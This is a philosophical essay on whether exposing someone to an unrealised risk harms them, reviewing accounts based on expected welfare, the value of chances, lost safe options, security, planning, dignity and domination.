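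A better reply starts from how economists interpret the price. They treat it as a ratio, with the value of a little more safety on top and the value of a little more money underneath. A poor woman's price may be low because a dollar matters a great deal to her, not because her life matters less. To find out what safety is worth to her in terms of well-being, one multiplies her price by the value of an extra dollar to her. I.e., for a small risk of death,

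price × value of an extra dollar ≈ probability of death × well-being lost by dying.

This correction answers the objection about poverty. But the right-hand side is just the fall in her expected welfare, so the defender must still show that a fall in expected welfare is a fall in welfare.

Children raise a different difficulty because toddlers don't spend their own money, so adults have to answer for them. In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the adult value for children, in guidance it has since withdrawn. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites a comment from W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who has written many of the wage studies, that the approach had "no sound rationale". The right multiple depends on how much adults would give up for a child's safety. Knowing that is useful when designing a cot, but it isn't evidence that a child is worse off for having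 been in a cot that could have collapsed but didn't.

Keating objects to putting a price on such things at all. He thinks cost-benefit analysis goes wrong by treating physical harm as one more cost to be traded against any other. He defines harm as the impairment of basic powers of agency, and thinks it is bad for the person who suffers it even when accepting it is the best thing to do, as when someone gives up a limb to save her life. He is arguing for stricter safety rules, not about pure risk. Applied to Roulette, his definition gives no obvious support to the risk harm thesis, because Target woke up with all her powers intact.

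### The stolen lottery ticket and the house below the dam

Suppose a thief takes a lottery ticket from a woman's coat the day before the draw. Her numbers don't come up, and she never notices that the ticket is gone. Many people would say that the thief still owes her the price of the ticket. *A person damaged his friend's lottery ticket*, a short ruling in Jewish law, reaches the same conclusion about a damaged ticket that turned out to be a loser, because people who cause damage must pay for it as of the time they caused it. If the thief owes her for a losing ticket, perhaps Shooter also owes Target for a danger that never materialized.

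Even the ticket's worth is unclear. In *How much is a lottery ticket worth?*, Deri values a two-dollar ticket for an $850 million jackpot in January 2021 at either $0.43 or $1,000, depending on how one looks at it. But the main problem with using the ticket as a test is that it was property until the draw, and its owner could have sold it or given it to a friend. We don't need a theory about the value of chances to explain why someone who steals an umbrella in a dry week owes its owner an umbrella.

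To test the chance by itself, we have to remove the ticket. Imagine that a company enters all its staff in a free prize draw without telling them. An employee with a grudge deletes a colleague's name, and the name would not have come up anyway. The colleague had paid nothing and had nothing to sell, and she didn't spend the week hoping to win. Deleting her name was unfair, but it is hard to say that her life went worse because of it. Target's situation resembles hers more than the ticket owner's, because Target had no way of selling her safety that night. (Courts do sometimes compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, but those patients failed to recover.)

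House prices seem to offer better evidence, because people lose large sums to hazards that never cause physical damage. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 until an engineer finds a crack in the dam upstream. Buyers hear about it and the price drops to $340,000, but the dam holds. An owner who has to sell that year loses $60,000, and one who wants to borrow against the house can borrow less. Both are worse off straight away. An owner who keeps the house until the authorities repair the dam and the price recovers may lose nothing.

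The price, however, depends on what buyers believe. A false rumour about a sound dam could also cost the owner $60,000, while an undiscovered crack would cost her nothing. So the fall in price is a real loss for some owners, but it doesn't measure the danger, and it doesn't occur in the cases of pure risk that the thesis is supposed to cover.

A defender who used the price that well-informed buyers would pay, instead of the price that actual buyers pay, would face the same problem as with informed desires. Buyers who also knew that the dam would hold would offer the full $400,000, just as Rowe's rational guardian would pay nothing to remove a risk that she knew to be idle. A price of $340,000 is right for someone who has to decide today whether to buy, but it doesn't measure how the owner's life is going.

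More generally, a price can reflect a future harm before any harm has occurred. If forecasters predict a drought for July, wheat for later delivery may become more expensive in April. People who have promised to supply wheat and now have to buy it at the higher price lose money. But the drought hasn't damaged anybody's crop yet, and it may never do so.

### Whether chances have value of their own

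The standard model assumes that once the draw is over, a losing ticket is worth the same as no ticket. Someone who believes that risk is a present cost could reject this assumption, which Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How valuable are chances?*, call *Chance Neutrality*. It holds that, given that something happens or that it doesn't, you should be indifferent to how likely it was. So given that Target wasn't shot, it should make no difference to her that there was a one-in-six chance she would be. If rationality required Chance Neutrality, no rational person could value having been safe over and above not getting hurt, and Finkelstein's cost of having been at risk would have to be zero.

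Stefánsson and Bradley argue that rationality doesn't require Chance Neutrality. Their argument uses two other principles. The *Principal Principle* is that your confidence should match the known chances, so if you know a die is fair, you should be one-sixth confident of a six. *Linearity* is the rule that each outcome counts in proportion to its chance. It is the central idea of the standard model, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory. Stefánsson and Bradley prove that if Chance Neutrality holds, the Principal Principle entails Linearity. Roughly, if only outcomes matter to you, and your confidence in each outcome equals its chance, you will weight each outcome by its chance. They think rationality requires the Principal Principle but not Linearity. It therefore can't require Chance Neutrality either, because the Principal Principle and Chance Neutrality together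 entail Linearity.

The central question is whether a rational person may violate Linearity. Orthodox decision theorists say she may not. One reason to think she may is that people like to settle some things by lot. A mother with one sweet and two equally deserving children might toss a coin for it. One child will get the sweet and the other will go without either way, so if only the outcome mattered, and both children mattered equally, she would have no reason to toss the coin. Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, argues that chances may have diminishing marginal utility, so that going from no chance to an even chance is worth more than going from an even chance to certainty. An even chance for each child would then be worth more in total than certainty for one and no chance for the other, which would explain why the mother tosses the coin.

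If chances do have a value of their own, Target may have lost rather less in Roulette than the expected-welfare calculation suggests. Suppose that the value of a chance of survival rises with the square root of the chance. Cutting Target's chance from certainty to five in six then removes about 9% of the value (√(5/6) is about 0.91), compared with about 17% on the expected-welfare calculation. A patient with only a one-in-six chance of survival would lose about 41% of the value of certain survival if somebody took that chance away.

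None of this solves Finkelstein's problem, which was to show that people who mind a chance are also worse off because of it. Stefánsson's later paper, *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, defends lotteries by appealing to the *moral* value of survival chances. That could explain why the child who lost the toss has no complaint against his mother, but it doesn't follow that his afternoon went any better than if she had just given the sweet to his sister.

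Bradley also points out in a 2014 draft that chances usually matter to people because of the outcomes they might lead to, although some climbers enjoy the risk itself. Bowen has a similar view of the desire to be safe.

The people who did lose something before the outcome was known, the ticket owner and the house owner, lost the option to sell. Placani accepts that a risk is by definition only a potential for harm, but she denies that it is merely a measurement. In her example, walking through a certain area carries a 59% risk of injury, and some people who know this won't go there. They have one fewer route, even if nobody would have attacked them.

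## Risk as a loss of safe options

Oberdiek thinks that a danger can deprive people of a safe route, and that this loss can harm them, whether or not they know about the danger. He bases the argument on the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

On Raz's account, an autonomous person makes her own life through her choices. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) quotes his conditions for this: she must use her mental abilities to choose what life to have, be free from coercion and manipulation, and have adequate options. Raz adds that the options must be acceptable. A robber who demands someone's money or her life leaves her with two options, but they are not an adequate range.

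Two of Raz's examples describe people who make choices all day but don't have autonomous lives. In one, a man falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there. He can decide when to eat and whether to scratch his ear, but nothing more important. In the other, a woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her, so she has no time to think about anything except escaping it.

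A loss of autonomy is a harm only if autonomy is part of what makes a life go well. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall assumes that it is, which means that people who live largely on their own terms are better off in at least one respect. He contrasts this with the idea that autonomy matters independently of anyone's interests. Many people think, for instance, that a doctor must respect a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment even when the treatment would clearly be better for the patient. Someone who values autonomy only in this second way could accept everything Oberdiek says about risk and options and still deny that risk harms anyone.

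### The trap on the path

Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk on someone is like laying a trap for her. Suppose someone hides a trap under the leaves on a woodland path. A woman who lives nearby always takes the other path, so the trap never catches her and she never learns of it. In a passage that Bowen quotes, Oberdiek first writes that the trap takes away the option of stepping there, then corrects himself and writes that it "renders unacceptable the exercise of the option". The woman can still walk down the path, but not safely, so it no longer counts towards her range of acceptable options. If someone laid enough traps, she would have no autonomy left, whether or not she knew about them.

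He developed the argument over three works. *Towards a Right Against Risking* (2009) introduces the trap and argues that people have a right against some risks. In the 2012 paper, he asks why imposing a risk needs any justification. Anthony Sebok reviewed that paper for the online law journal Jotwell in *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), and describes it as an attempt to reconcile two ordinary thoughts. One is that risks matter only because of the injuries they might lead to. The other is that a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still wronged the pedestrian she nearly hit.

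The 2012 paper calls the loss of options a *non-material* harm. Oberdiek counts fear and disruption, as well as injury, as material harms, so a pure risk causes no material harm. But he thinks a person also has what he calls a normative life, which extends beyond her body and experiences. He cites Thomas Nagel, who held that things can happen to a person outside the boundaries of his body and mind. Betrayal is the usual example, since a friend can betray you without your finding out. Oberdiek thinks you can lose safe options in the same way.

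Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk* (2017) adds an account of what makes an option unsafe. How frequently a harm occurs depends on how one describes the case. Kenneth Simons, who reviewed the book for Jotwell in 2018, points out that a man's chance of dying in a car crash may differ depending on whether one counts him as an American male, an actor born in Indiana or a regular smoker. Oberdiek's solution is to treat risk as relative to evidence, and to require people to describe the risks they impose in a way they could justify to those who bear them. In practice this means using the gravest description. Anyone who puts West Virginia coal miners at risk has to consider the danger to miners, not the lower average for everyone in coal country. Simons asks whether one must then also consider the higher danger to inattentive miners. Rowe worries instead that a probability based on someone's evidence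 can't close a path the way a trap does.

### The bullet beside the head

The 2009 paper applies the argument to a shooting, in a passage that Placani quotes at length. Someone fires a gun at you without your knowledge, and the bullet passes just beside your head. If you had moved left, you would have died. Oberdiek concludes that the shot significantly restricted your freedom of safe movement and therefore diminished your autonomy. It makes no difference that you did not want to move left, just as it makes no difference that the woman preferred the other path.

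"Significantly" seems too strong. The bullet made a few inches of air unsafe for a fraction of a second, and Raz's condition requires enough options to choose what life to lead. Losing those few inches doesn't make you any more like the man in the pit. The woman on the island is a better comparison, since danger takes away her autonomy, but it does so because she knows about the animal. If it had stalked her for years without her noticing, she could have spent the time fishing and building a house.

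Oberdiek does not claim that every risk has this effect. In a note to the 2012 paper, he says that a real trap in a remote forest does not reduce his autonomy, because he lives and works in a city. But a person can lose autonomy well before she is down to a single option. The harmful cases begin somewhere between the forest trap and the island, and the bullet seems much closer to the trap.

### Ferretti's version

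In "Risk Imposition and Freedom" (2016), Maria Paola Ferretti agrees with Oberdiek that one should look at options, but she drops the appeal to autonomy. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, she relies instead on *negative freedom*, the absence of external obstacles. Economists call the alternatives a person can choose from an *opportunity set*. Ferretti thinks that a risk makes this set smaller by reducing the number of *compossible* options, those a person can have together.

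Sebok objects that risk "limits" options only metaphorically, because the victim often has as many choices as before, and the risk just makes a bad result more likely. Compossibility helps to answer this objection. The woman can still walk down the path with the trap on it, but she can't do that and also go dancing that evening, so the trap has literally removed a combination of options. This answer works for a trap that catches everyone who steps on it. But a trap might spring only one time in six, as in roulette. If it would not have sprung today, she could have taken the path and gone dancing, and it is no longer clear which combination she lost.

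Ferretti presents her view as broadly Kantian, and holds that we owe other people a certain measure of overall freedom because they are moral agents. She also doesn't claim that risk lowers anyone's welfare, so she doesn't have to show that autonomy is part of well-being. But her view then supports the risk harm thesis only with the further premise that having less freedom makes a person's life go worse.

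### Whether autonomy requires options

Bowen tests the argument with a case he calls Two Doors. Chooser has to pick between doors A and B, which stand for two valuable things she could do. Locker locks door B without her knowledge, and she picks A. If an autonomous choice requires an adequate range of options, hers was not autonomous, because only one door would have opened. And if autonomy is part of well-being, Locker harmed her.

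Some philosophers think that a choice can be autonomous without such a range, and that what matters is how the person arrived at it. Bowen builds one such view from the work of Serena Olsaretti. She holds that a choice is not voluntary if the person made it *because* she had no acceptable alternative, and she understands autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and decide which to act on. Chooser thought that both doors were open and picked the one she liked, so on this view Locker did not affect her autonomy. The same goes for pure risk in general, since losing an option can't be a person's reason for a choice if she doesn't know she has lost it.

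Bowen objects that only people who accept Raz's condition can use the argument, and that an answer about risk would be better if it didn't rely on something so controversial. He does not say which view of autonomy is correct. His objection is fairly weak, since any account of harm has to assume something contested about what is good for people.

An example from John Locke, which Simons recalls, favours Raz. A man wakes up in a room with someone he enjoys talking to, and he stays to talk without knowing that the door is locked. Locke says the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave. Most people would agree that he lacks something. It's harder to say that he is worse off for it if he has a good conversation and somebody unlocks the door before he wants to go. So the example supports Ferretti's claim about freedom better than it supports a claim about harm.

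Bowen reports a problem that the philosopher Ben Colburn raised with the word "adequate". Someone with fifty good options who loses one still has an adequate range, so most risks would not reduce her autonomy. The obvious fix is to say that losing any option reduces autonomy to some extent. But then the trap in the remote forest harms everyone who could travel there, which Oberdiek wanted to deny.

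### Infants, animals and sleepers

Other objections concern people who have no choices to lose. Placani imagines someone firing a gun at a person in a coma. The shot puts her in danger but doesn't restrict her movements, because she wasn't going to move. Bowen mentions very young children, people with severe mental disabilities and people in the late stages of Alzheimer's disease. He argues that a baby has no autonomy yet, so even killing her would not frustrate it, and merely risking her death can't either. The same holds for his dog. Kicking the dog harms her just as kicking a person harms the person, but on this account only the person could suffer a risk harm.

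One reply is that the baby will have autonomy later. Oberdiek cites Feinberg's argument that children have a right to an open future. Bowen answers that if the baby survives, she grows up with all the choices she would have had anyway. Bowen is right about roulette, but other risks can last into adulthood. In 2018 the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Maheshwari and Nyholm quote the ethicist Julian Savulescu, who called this "genetic Russian Roulette" because unintended mutations could cause cancer later in life. If one of the girls reaches adulthood with a higher risk of cancer, smoking or working with radiation may be more dangerous for her than for other people. Oberdiek could count that as a loss of options that began when she was an embryo.

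Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that some risks are wrong because they put people at the mercy of someone else's unchecked power, and their view faces a similar objection. One of their replies is that different risks can be wrong for different reasons, so endangering a child might be wrong because it is a failure of care. Oberdiek could likewise say that different risks can be harmful for different reasons, without giving up the risk harm thesis. But Shooter's game seems objectionable in much the same way whether she plays it with Target or with a baby, and lost options can't be what the two cases have in common.

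Target herself is a difficult case because she is asleep. Bowen asks which valuable option Shooter takes from her. Death would have taken all her options, but Bowen replies that Shooter only *risked* taking them. He illustrates this by adding a second stage to Two Doors. Chooser must now pick between A1 and A2 if she goes through door A, or between B1 and B2 if she goes through door B. Locker locks B, and Chooser goes through A and picks A1 or A2. Her second choice is autonomous even if her first was not. Otherwise one non-autonomous choice would make every later choice non-autonomous, which is implausible. By the same reasoning, all of Target's choices the next morning are autonomous.

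A better answer is that Target lost the option of sleeping safely in her own bed. Bowen allows that Shooter might have stopped Target's choice to go to sleep from being autonomous, but that depends on when Shooter planned the game. If Shooter had already planned it when Target went to bed at eleven, the bed was more dangerous than it looked when she chose it over, say, a friend's sofa. If Shooter had the idea at three in the morning, the bed was as safe as it looked when she chose it. It would be strange if this difference in timing settled whether Shooter harmed her.

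Whether the victim is awake makes little difference. In Sebok's version of roulette, she is sitting at her dinner table, unaware of the revolver. No bullet is fired, and afterwards she has the same options as before. One could reply that she had fewer safe options while the gun was pointed at her, as a prisoner has less freedom until his release, but that harm would be as brief and slight as the dip in Target's expected welfare.

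In a case from Simons, a surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, and the danger lasts for years. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, but nothing the patient does will make that more likely, so none of his options has become less safe than the others. If we say that all of them have become equally dangerous, then "he has lost safe options" only means that he is more likely to die.

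### The complaint about moving left

Placani thinks the bullet case misrepresents the victim's complaint. A victim of attempted murder would care that somebody had the audacity to try to kill her and could have succeeded. She might well say that one move to the left would have killed her, but the fact that she couldn't safely have moved is incidental.

Two points support Oberdiek here. First, he separates whether an agent is culpable from whether her act is permissible, and much of the horror of attempted murder comes from the killer's intention. A careless hunter's stray bullet would have made the same few inches of air unsafe. Second, he says in the 2009 paper that a person who wrongly imposes a risk acts as if she had authority over someone else's life. This is much closer to what the victim would say, but it describes how the gunman treated the victim, and it would be just as true if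 the bullet had gone nowhere near any place she might have stepped.

Simons gives a pair of cases that avoid the problem of intention. You are sitting in a chair, and someone wants to kill you. In one case he fires a gun that will kill you only if you sit perfectly still. In the other he sets up a contraption that will kill you if you move at all. The gun makes one of your options unsafe, while the contraption leaves you only one safe option. If the range of safe options is what matters, the contraption is much worse. But if you were planning to sit still, the gun is plainly the greater threat. If there is a 95% chance that you will sit still, the gun has a 95% chance of killing you and the contraption has a 5% chance.

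The general point is easier to see as a formula. Suppose you have n options. Let q₁ be the probability that you take the first one and r₁ the probability that it kills you if you do, and so on for the others. Your overall risk of death is

q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ.

Oberdiek counts the options that carry too high a risk of death. But when someone endangers people, they mostly care about their overall risk of death, which is the sum of each option's risk multiplied by the probability that they take it. Oberdiek could fix the chair cases by giving more weight to the options that people are more likely to take. But if he weights each option's risk by that probability, he gets the overall risk of death again, and the options no longer explain why it matters.

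In *What's Wrong with Risk?*, Parr and Slavny (2019) object to the autonomy account on related grounds. Even without a theory of what makes acts wrong, we can see that if an act is wrong, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it. They infer that the reason an act is wrong is closely related to the reason it is wrong to risk it. Killing you would not be wrong mainly because it stopped you from moving to the left, so it would be odd if nearly killing you were wrong mainly for that reason. They also argue that the account can't explain why pure risks are wrong in a deterministic world. Earlier events would have already settled that you wouldn't move, so it's less clear that the bullet took away your option of moving.

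### Mined fields and unsafe streets

Bowen concedes that someone who accepts Raz's condition could still say that risk is sometimes harmful. He concludes only that the account is too restrictive to explain why pure risk matters morally. The account does fit some dangers well.

Suppose a village's best farmland is full of landmines from an old war. The villagers know about the mines and stay out, so nobody has stepped on one for years. By the formula above, the mines now pose almost no risk, because the probability that anyone enters the fields is close to zero. But the village loses a harvest every year. An official who looked only at the casualty figures would badly underestimate the harm the mines do, because those figures leave out what an account based on options includes, the villagers' loss of the option to farm the land safely.

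Unsafe neighbourhoods are similar. Maheshwari and Nyholm quote Wolff and de-Shalit on a person who is afraid of being attacked in the street. She may pay for taxis everywhere, or stay at home and miss many opportunities. Either way she is worse off, even if no one ever attacks her.

In both cases, however, people lose the options because they know about the danger or fear it, so even the ex post view can count these losses as harms. Maheshwari and Nyholm describe a real case that comes closer to pure risk. In March 2020, employers sent cleaners into offices where people with the coronavirus had been working, without telling the cleaners. One of them, Ms Carrion, worked at Citigroup and did not catch the virus. She said she would have skipped the shift if she had known. She has a good complaint about her choices, but it is mostly about the missing information, because a warning would have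 let her stay at home without making the office any safer.

Suppose that nobody in the village knows about the mines, so that the case is one of pure risk. One farmer ploughs a mined field for thirty years and never hits a mine. Her thirty harvests are the same as she would have had from a safe field. Her neighbour never wanted to farm the land and keeps sheep on the hill. The mines have made one of his options unsafe, but it is one he had no use for, like door B. Anyone who says the mines harmed him has to believe that his life went worse because he couldn't safely have done something he never wanted to do.

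## Risk as a loss of security or dignity

The farmer who ploughed a mined field for thirty years never lost a harvest, but only because he was lucky. Some philosophers think that depending on luck in this way is bad for a person even if nothing goes wrong. Others focus more on how people treat those they endanger, and think Shooter harmed Target by acting as though she were entitled to risk Target's life. Neither view requires the victim to have lost an option she might have used.

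### Depending on luck

Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, develops the idea about luck with two versions of a demolition. In both, Allie blows up a building and kills a man called Bruce, who is inside. In the first version the building is silent, and Allie thinks there is a 0.01 chance that it contains anyone. In the second she hears a voice that could be a television, and puts the chance at 0.8. Lazar argues that the killing is worse in the second version, partly because Allie does more damage to Bruce's security. This damage doesn't depend on his death. If Charlie had been in the same danger and survived, Allie would have set back his interest in security just as she set back Bruce's.

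Lazar understands security as the *robust* avoidance of wrongful harm. He takes the idea of robustness from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that some goods depend on what would happen in other circumstances as well as on what does happen. A companion who would drop a man if he lost his money is not his friend, even if the man stays rich for life. Similarly, a person is secure only if she would still have escaped wrongful harm had her luck been worse. Target was not secure, having escaped death only because the bullet happened to be in one of the other five chambers.

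Lazar thinks this would be bad for her because secure people can plan and have peace of mind. He adds that they have more control over their lives, which he treats as part of autonomy. Their security also tends to come from other people's goodwill, which he thinks is good for them to have even if they never need to draw on it.

In Roulette, Target slept as peacefully as on any other night, so a loss of peace of mind cannot explain why the risk would be a harm. Lazar calls peace of mind a contingent benefit of security, and relies on control and goodwill to argue that security is valuable in itself.

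Bowen thinks the appeal to control is open to the same objections as the option-based view of autonomy, including the one about babies. It also has a separate difficulty, which is that how much control people have often doesn't match how safe they are. A passenger on a well-maintained airliner has no control over the flight but is safer than a man driving himself to the airport, who has plenty of control. Target, like the passenger, had no control. While Shooter stayed in her own room, Target's survival depended on Shooter's decency, and when Shooter pulled the trigger it depended on where the cylinder had stopped. Target had no say over either, so the change made Target's situation worse without taking away any control.

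Lazar could say that relying on a decent person isn't relying on luck. That seems right, but it implies that goodwill is what matters, rather than control.

Goodwill is relevant to Target's situation because she thought she lived with someone who would never hurt her, and she was wrong. Bowen doubts that other people's dispositions affect anyone's well-being outside valuable relationships, and it is hard to believe that a woman's life goes better because strangers she will never meet wish her well. But housemates can be friends, and having a false friend is a standard example of a misfortune one might never discover.

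However, Target may have lacked Shooter's goodwill long before Shooter endangered her. If Shooter was the kind of person who would play roulette with a sleeping housemate, she probably already was last week, when the gun was in a drawer. Pulling the trigger revealed her lack of goodwill but didn't cause it.

Lazar considers a related case in which Allie thinks there is only a 0.01 chance that someone is in the building, but would have gone ahead at any chance up to 0.8. He is unsure what to say, but eventually suggests judging the act by the risk she knowingly accepted and counting her further recklessness against her character. This is a reasonable way to judge Allie, but if the question is how much goodwill Bruce can rely on, what she would have done surely matters as much as what she did.

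The account also seems to measure Allie's conduct better than Bruce's situation elsewhere. For Lazar, the damage to Bruce's security depends mostly on Allie's estimate of the danger, as long as she is sincere and sane, though he allows that Bruce's probabilities and objective ones might matter too. In one example, she hears a scream from a building in central London and honestly takes it for a bushbaby's call. Her stupid mistake then leaves Bruce more secure than if she had recognised the scream and gone ahead anyway.

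Or suppose that Allie knows of ten people who might be inside, each equally likely to be the one who is there. The chance that she will kill someone is still 0.8, but the chance that she will kill Bruce is only 0.08. Lazar tentatively thinks that she undermines Bruce's security just as much as if he were the only person who could be inside. She has certainly behaved just as badly, but if security is a good that Bruce himself enjoys, he should have much more of it when his risk is a tenth as large.

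### Making plans in unsuspected danger

John (2011), in *Security, Knowledge and Well-being*, asks whether being at risk of not meeting your physical needs in the future makes you worse off now. He rejects the idea that security is valuable because it frees people from fear, which would not apply to pure risk anyway, and bases his own answer on planning.

In *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, Herington (2019) argues that a person is worse off if she can't make reasonable plans. A plan is reasonable only if the beliefs it depends on are likely to be true, and every plan depends on the belief that the planner will be alive and well enough to carry it out. Herington concludes that someone whose life is in grave danger can't make reasonable plans, and so is worse off, whether or not she knows about the danger.

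John borrows here from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge on which facts that a believer can't see may leave her belief unjustified. A woman who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time, but only by luck. Someone who makes plans while in unsuspected danger is in a similar position, even if she lives to carry them out. The argument also applies to people who are asleep, because they still have plans. When Shooter pulled the trigger, Target still planned to go to work in the morning, and for that moment her plan rested on an assumption that could easily have been false.

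Herington tests such claims on three women whose lives are alike until they turn thirty, when each has a heart scan. Ava learns that she has a defect with a 30% chance of killing her in any given year. Bao has the same defect, but because of a laboratory mix-up she is told that she is healthy. Carol's heart is fine, and she knows it. For the next ten years they make the same choices and have the same successes, and at forty all three die in a car accident. The defect never does anything, though Bao's chance of surviving it for ten years was only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Herington asks whether Bao's life was any worse than Carol's.

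He chose a heart defect because, if a gunman had endangered Bao, people's judgements about how well her life went would be mixed up with their judgements about how the gunman treated her.

Herington agrees that anyone choosing between the two lives in advance should prefer Carol's, but he wants to know how the lives compare once they are over. He distinguishes between being safe, believing that you are safe, and feeling safe. People with anxiety disorders, for example, may believe they are safe without feeling safe. In his view, the belief and the feeling can each be good for a person in themselves, but the mere fact of being safe can't. Bao had both the belief and the feeling, so he concludes that her life was as good as Carol's.

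He thinks that believing you are safe is enough for planning. He adds a fourth woman, Dina, who is healthy but convinced, despite plenty of evidence to the contrary, that she has Ava's defect. Dina and Ava both make only the shortest plans, and neither achieves much. Dina's healthy heart doesn't help her plan, while Bao plans as freely as Carol.

John could answer that Bao's plans are still worse than Carol's because they assume something improbable. Herington replies by asking why planning matters, apart from helping people get what they want. Planning may help them understand their own actions or connect the different periods of their lives. It may also turn good fortune into achievement, as when someone makes a million dollars by planning and running a business rather than by inheriting it. He thinks planning can do all this even when the planner's assumptions are unlikely to be true.

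This reply is weakest on achievement, because luck can spoil an achievement. Someone who doubles her savings by staking them on red hasn't achieved what a good investor has, because she made the money by luck. If Bao writes a novel in her thirties, she is lucky to be alive to write it, but the novel is still entirely her own work. So Herington seems to be right about Bao, and if ten years of grave danger didn't affect her plans, then a few seconds of it didn't affect Target's either.

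### Insecurity as disadvantage

Insecurity also plays a large role in political philosophy. In their 2007 book *Disadvantage*, Wolff and de-Shalit start from the capability theory of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which looks at what people are able to do and be. These doings and beings, such as staying healthy or having friends, are called *functionings*. Wolff and de-Shalit add that people need genuine opportunities for *secure* functionings. A tenant whose landlord could evict her tomorrow is worse off than a neighbour in an identical flat with a long lease. In *On Fertile Functionings*, Wolff and de-Shalit explain that it matters to people both that they can sustain what they have and that they don't have to worry about losing it.

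Only involuntary insecurity counts as a disadvantage, so a keen climber isn't disadvantaged by the risk of climbing. The book adds, in a sentence the Fairness Foundation quotes, that some people can secure one functioning only by putting another at risk, while others don't have to. A man who takes dangerous work on a scaffold to pay the rent is an example. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this is part of the book's answer to those who blame disadvantaged people for their situation, since people who have to give something up to avoid going hungry are often less responsible for lacking it.

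If a person doesn't know about the danger, the worry and the forced choices disappear, but she still can't count on keeping what she has. That is a good reason for a government to help her in advance, but it doesn't follow that she is worse off if she keeps everything. Suppose a pension fund is secretly insolvent for a year, until a new owner rescues it. Its pensioners need protection during that year, but their pensions still arrive every month.

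### Dignity

Placani argues that certain risks harm people by setting back their interest in dignity. Her view has an advantage over those that appeal to planning or peace of mind, because people can be insulted, just as they can be betrayed, without knowing it.

She argues that someone who acts with the intention to hurt another person acts for a bad reason, and so acts wrongly even if nothing comes of it, unless something like self-defence justifies the act. Acting with this intention also makes the other person a target, which denies that person's equal moral standing. Everyone has an interest in not being treated like that, so exposing the victim to the risk damages that interest before anyone knows whether the bullet will hit.

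In one of Placani's examples, a man who grabs a woman intending to assault her has already harmed her, even if he leaves no mark. If he grabs her to push her out of the path of a car, he may bruise her, but he doesn't insult her. In another example, a daughter takes aim at her mother from a distance, and a passing car blocks the shot. Placani thinks the mother is worse off than before, although nothing touched her.

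Some would say that dignity is a worth everybody has simply as a person, so Shooter could not have reduced it. Placani replies that dignity wouldn't need protecting if nobody could damage it. She thinks dignity is relational. A person's relationship to the world around her is as much a part of her life as her body or her wealth, and someone who denies her equal standing worsens that relationship. Placani can also point out that Stephen Perry, who denies that risk is a harm, includes dignity in his list of core interests.

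But someone can deny a person's standing without damaging it. If a man insists that he owns your house, you still own it, and you have a problem only if he convinces the land registry. Shooter convinced no one, and the next morning Target had the same standing as before with her friends, her employer and the courts. The only change was that one person had treated her with contempt. People disagree about whether this alone can make a life go worse, much as they disagree about undiscovered betrayal. It is at least a plausible candidate for a harm, and it could happen to a baby, unlike lost options or spoiled plans.

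Placani also uses an argument from Feinberg that doesn't mention dignity. Suppose someone breaks a promise and, by a fluke, the promisee ends up better off. Feinberg thinks the promisee has still suffered a harm of a kind, because she had an interest in being able to settle that part of her future. He holds that almost all wrongs are harms to some extent. If he is right, wronging Target was probably enough to harm her. But this makes the risk harm thesis almost trivial, because anyone who agreed that Shooter had wronged Target could conclude that Shooter had harmed Target without considering risk.

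### How far the dignity account reaches

Placani defends her account only for unconsented risks aimed at harm, so it leaves out drunk drivers like Beth and may leave out Shooter too. She contrasts people who are trying to hurt someone with Martin, who deliberately makes a drag race more dangerous by putting obstacles on the course. He thinks danger makes the race more fun, but he would be devastated if anyone got hurt. If Shooter wanted only the thrill and hoped for an empty chamber, she was more like Martin, and the main argument doesn't cover the best-known case in the literature. Placani says that reckless and negligent risks can also set back dignity, but she doesn't try to say which ones do.

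Lazar offers a way to extend the account. Besides undermining Bruce's security, he thinks, Allie shows disrespect for him, and the amount of disrespect depends on the risk she is willing to take. Let B be the commercial value of the demolition and V the value of not killing an innocent person. By going ahead when she thinks the chance of killing someone is 0.8, Allie shows that she takes B to be at least 0.8V, or in other words that

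V ≤ 1.25B.

She treats sparing an innocent person as worth at most one and a quarter times the profits. In the silent building, the same reasoning implies that she values it at no more than 100 times the profits, which may still be insultingly low but is much better. She can disrespect Bruce without bearing him any ill will, since indifference is disrespectful enough.

In Roulette, the chance of killing Target is one in six, so V ≤ 6B. If Shooter plays for a minute's excitement, she treats Target's life as worth no more than six minutes of excitement. Lazar uses this reasoning to show how seriously Allie wrongs Bruce, not how badly off she leaves him. But Placani could use it to explain how Shooter insults Target without wanting to hurt her.

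### Unchecked power

Maheshwari and Nyholm hold that imposing a risk on someone can be an exercise of unchecked power over her, which political philosophers call *domination*. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes with him but could at any moment, and the slave can do nothing about it.

One of the cases they begin with comes from Chandler, Arizona, where Google was testing self-driving taxis in 2018. Some residents slashed the cars' tyres, threw rocks at them and waved guns. One of the cars had nearly hit a resident's ten-year-old son. Nobody was trying to hurt the boy, so Placani's main argument doesn't apply. The domination view can explain why residents might object even to fairly safe cars, because a company was deciding how much danger their children would face and they had no say. The same cars would have been less objectionable if the town had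 been able to ban them and had decided to allow them.

Maheshwari's survey lists this view separately from the views that risk is harmful, and in her earlier article she denies that being at risk is in itself a loss of well-being. So she treats domination as a way of wronging people rather than harming them.

One could argue that it is a harm as well. Pettit counts protection from other people's arbitrary will as a good, and Herington accepts that a few kinds of security may contribute directly to well-being because they are part of goods like this. But Herington points out that such goods don't require security in general. To have someone's love, for instance, you need her care to survive changes in her attitude towards you, but it needn't survive every possible misfortune.

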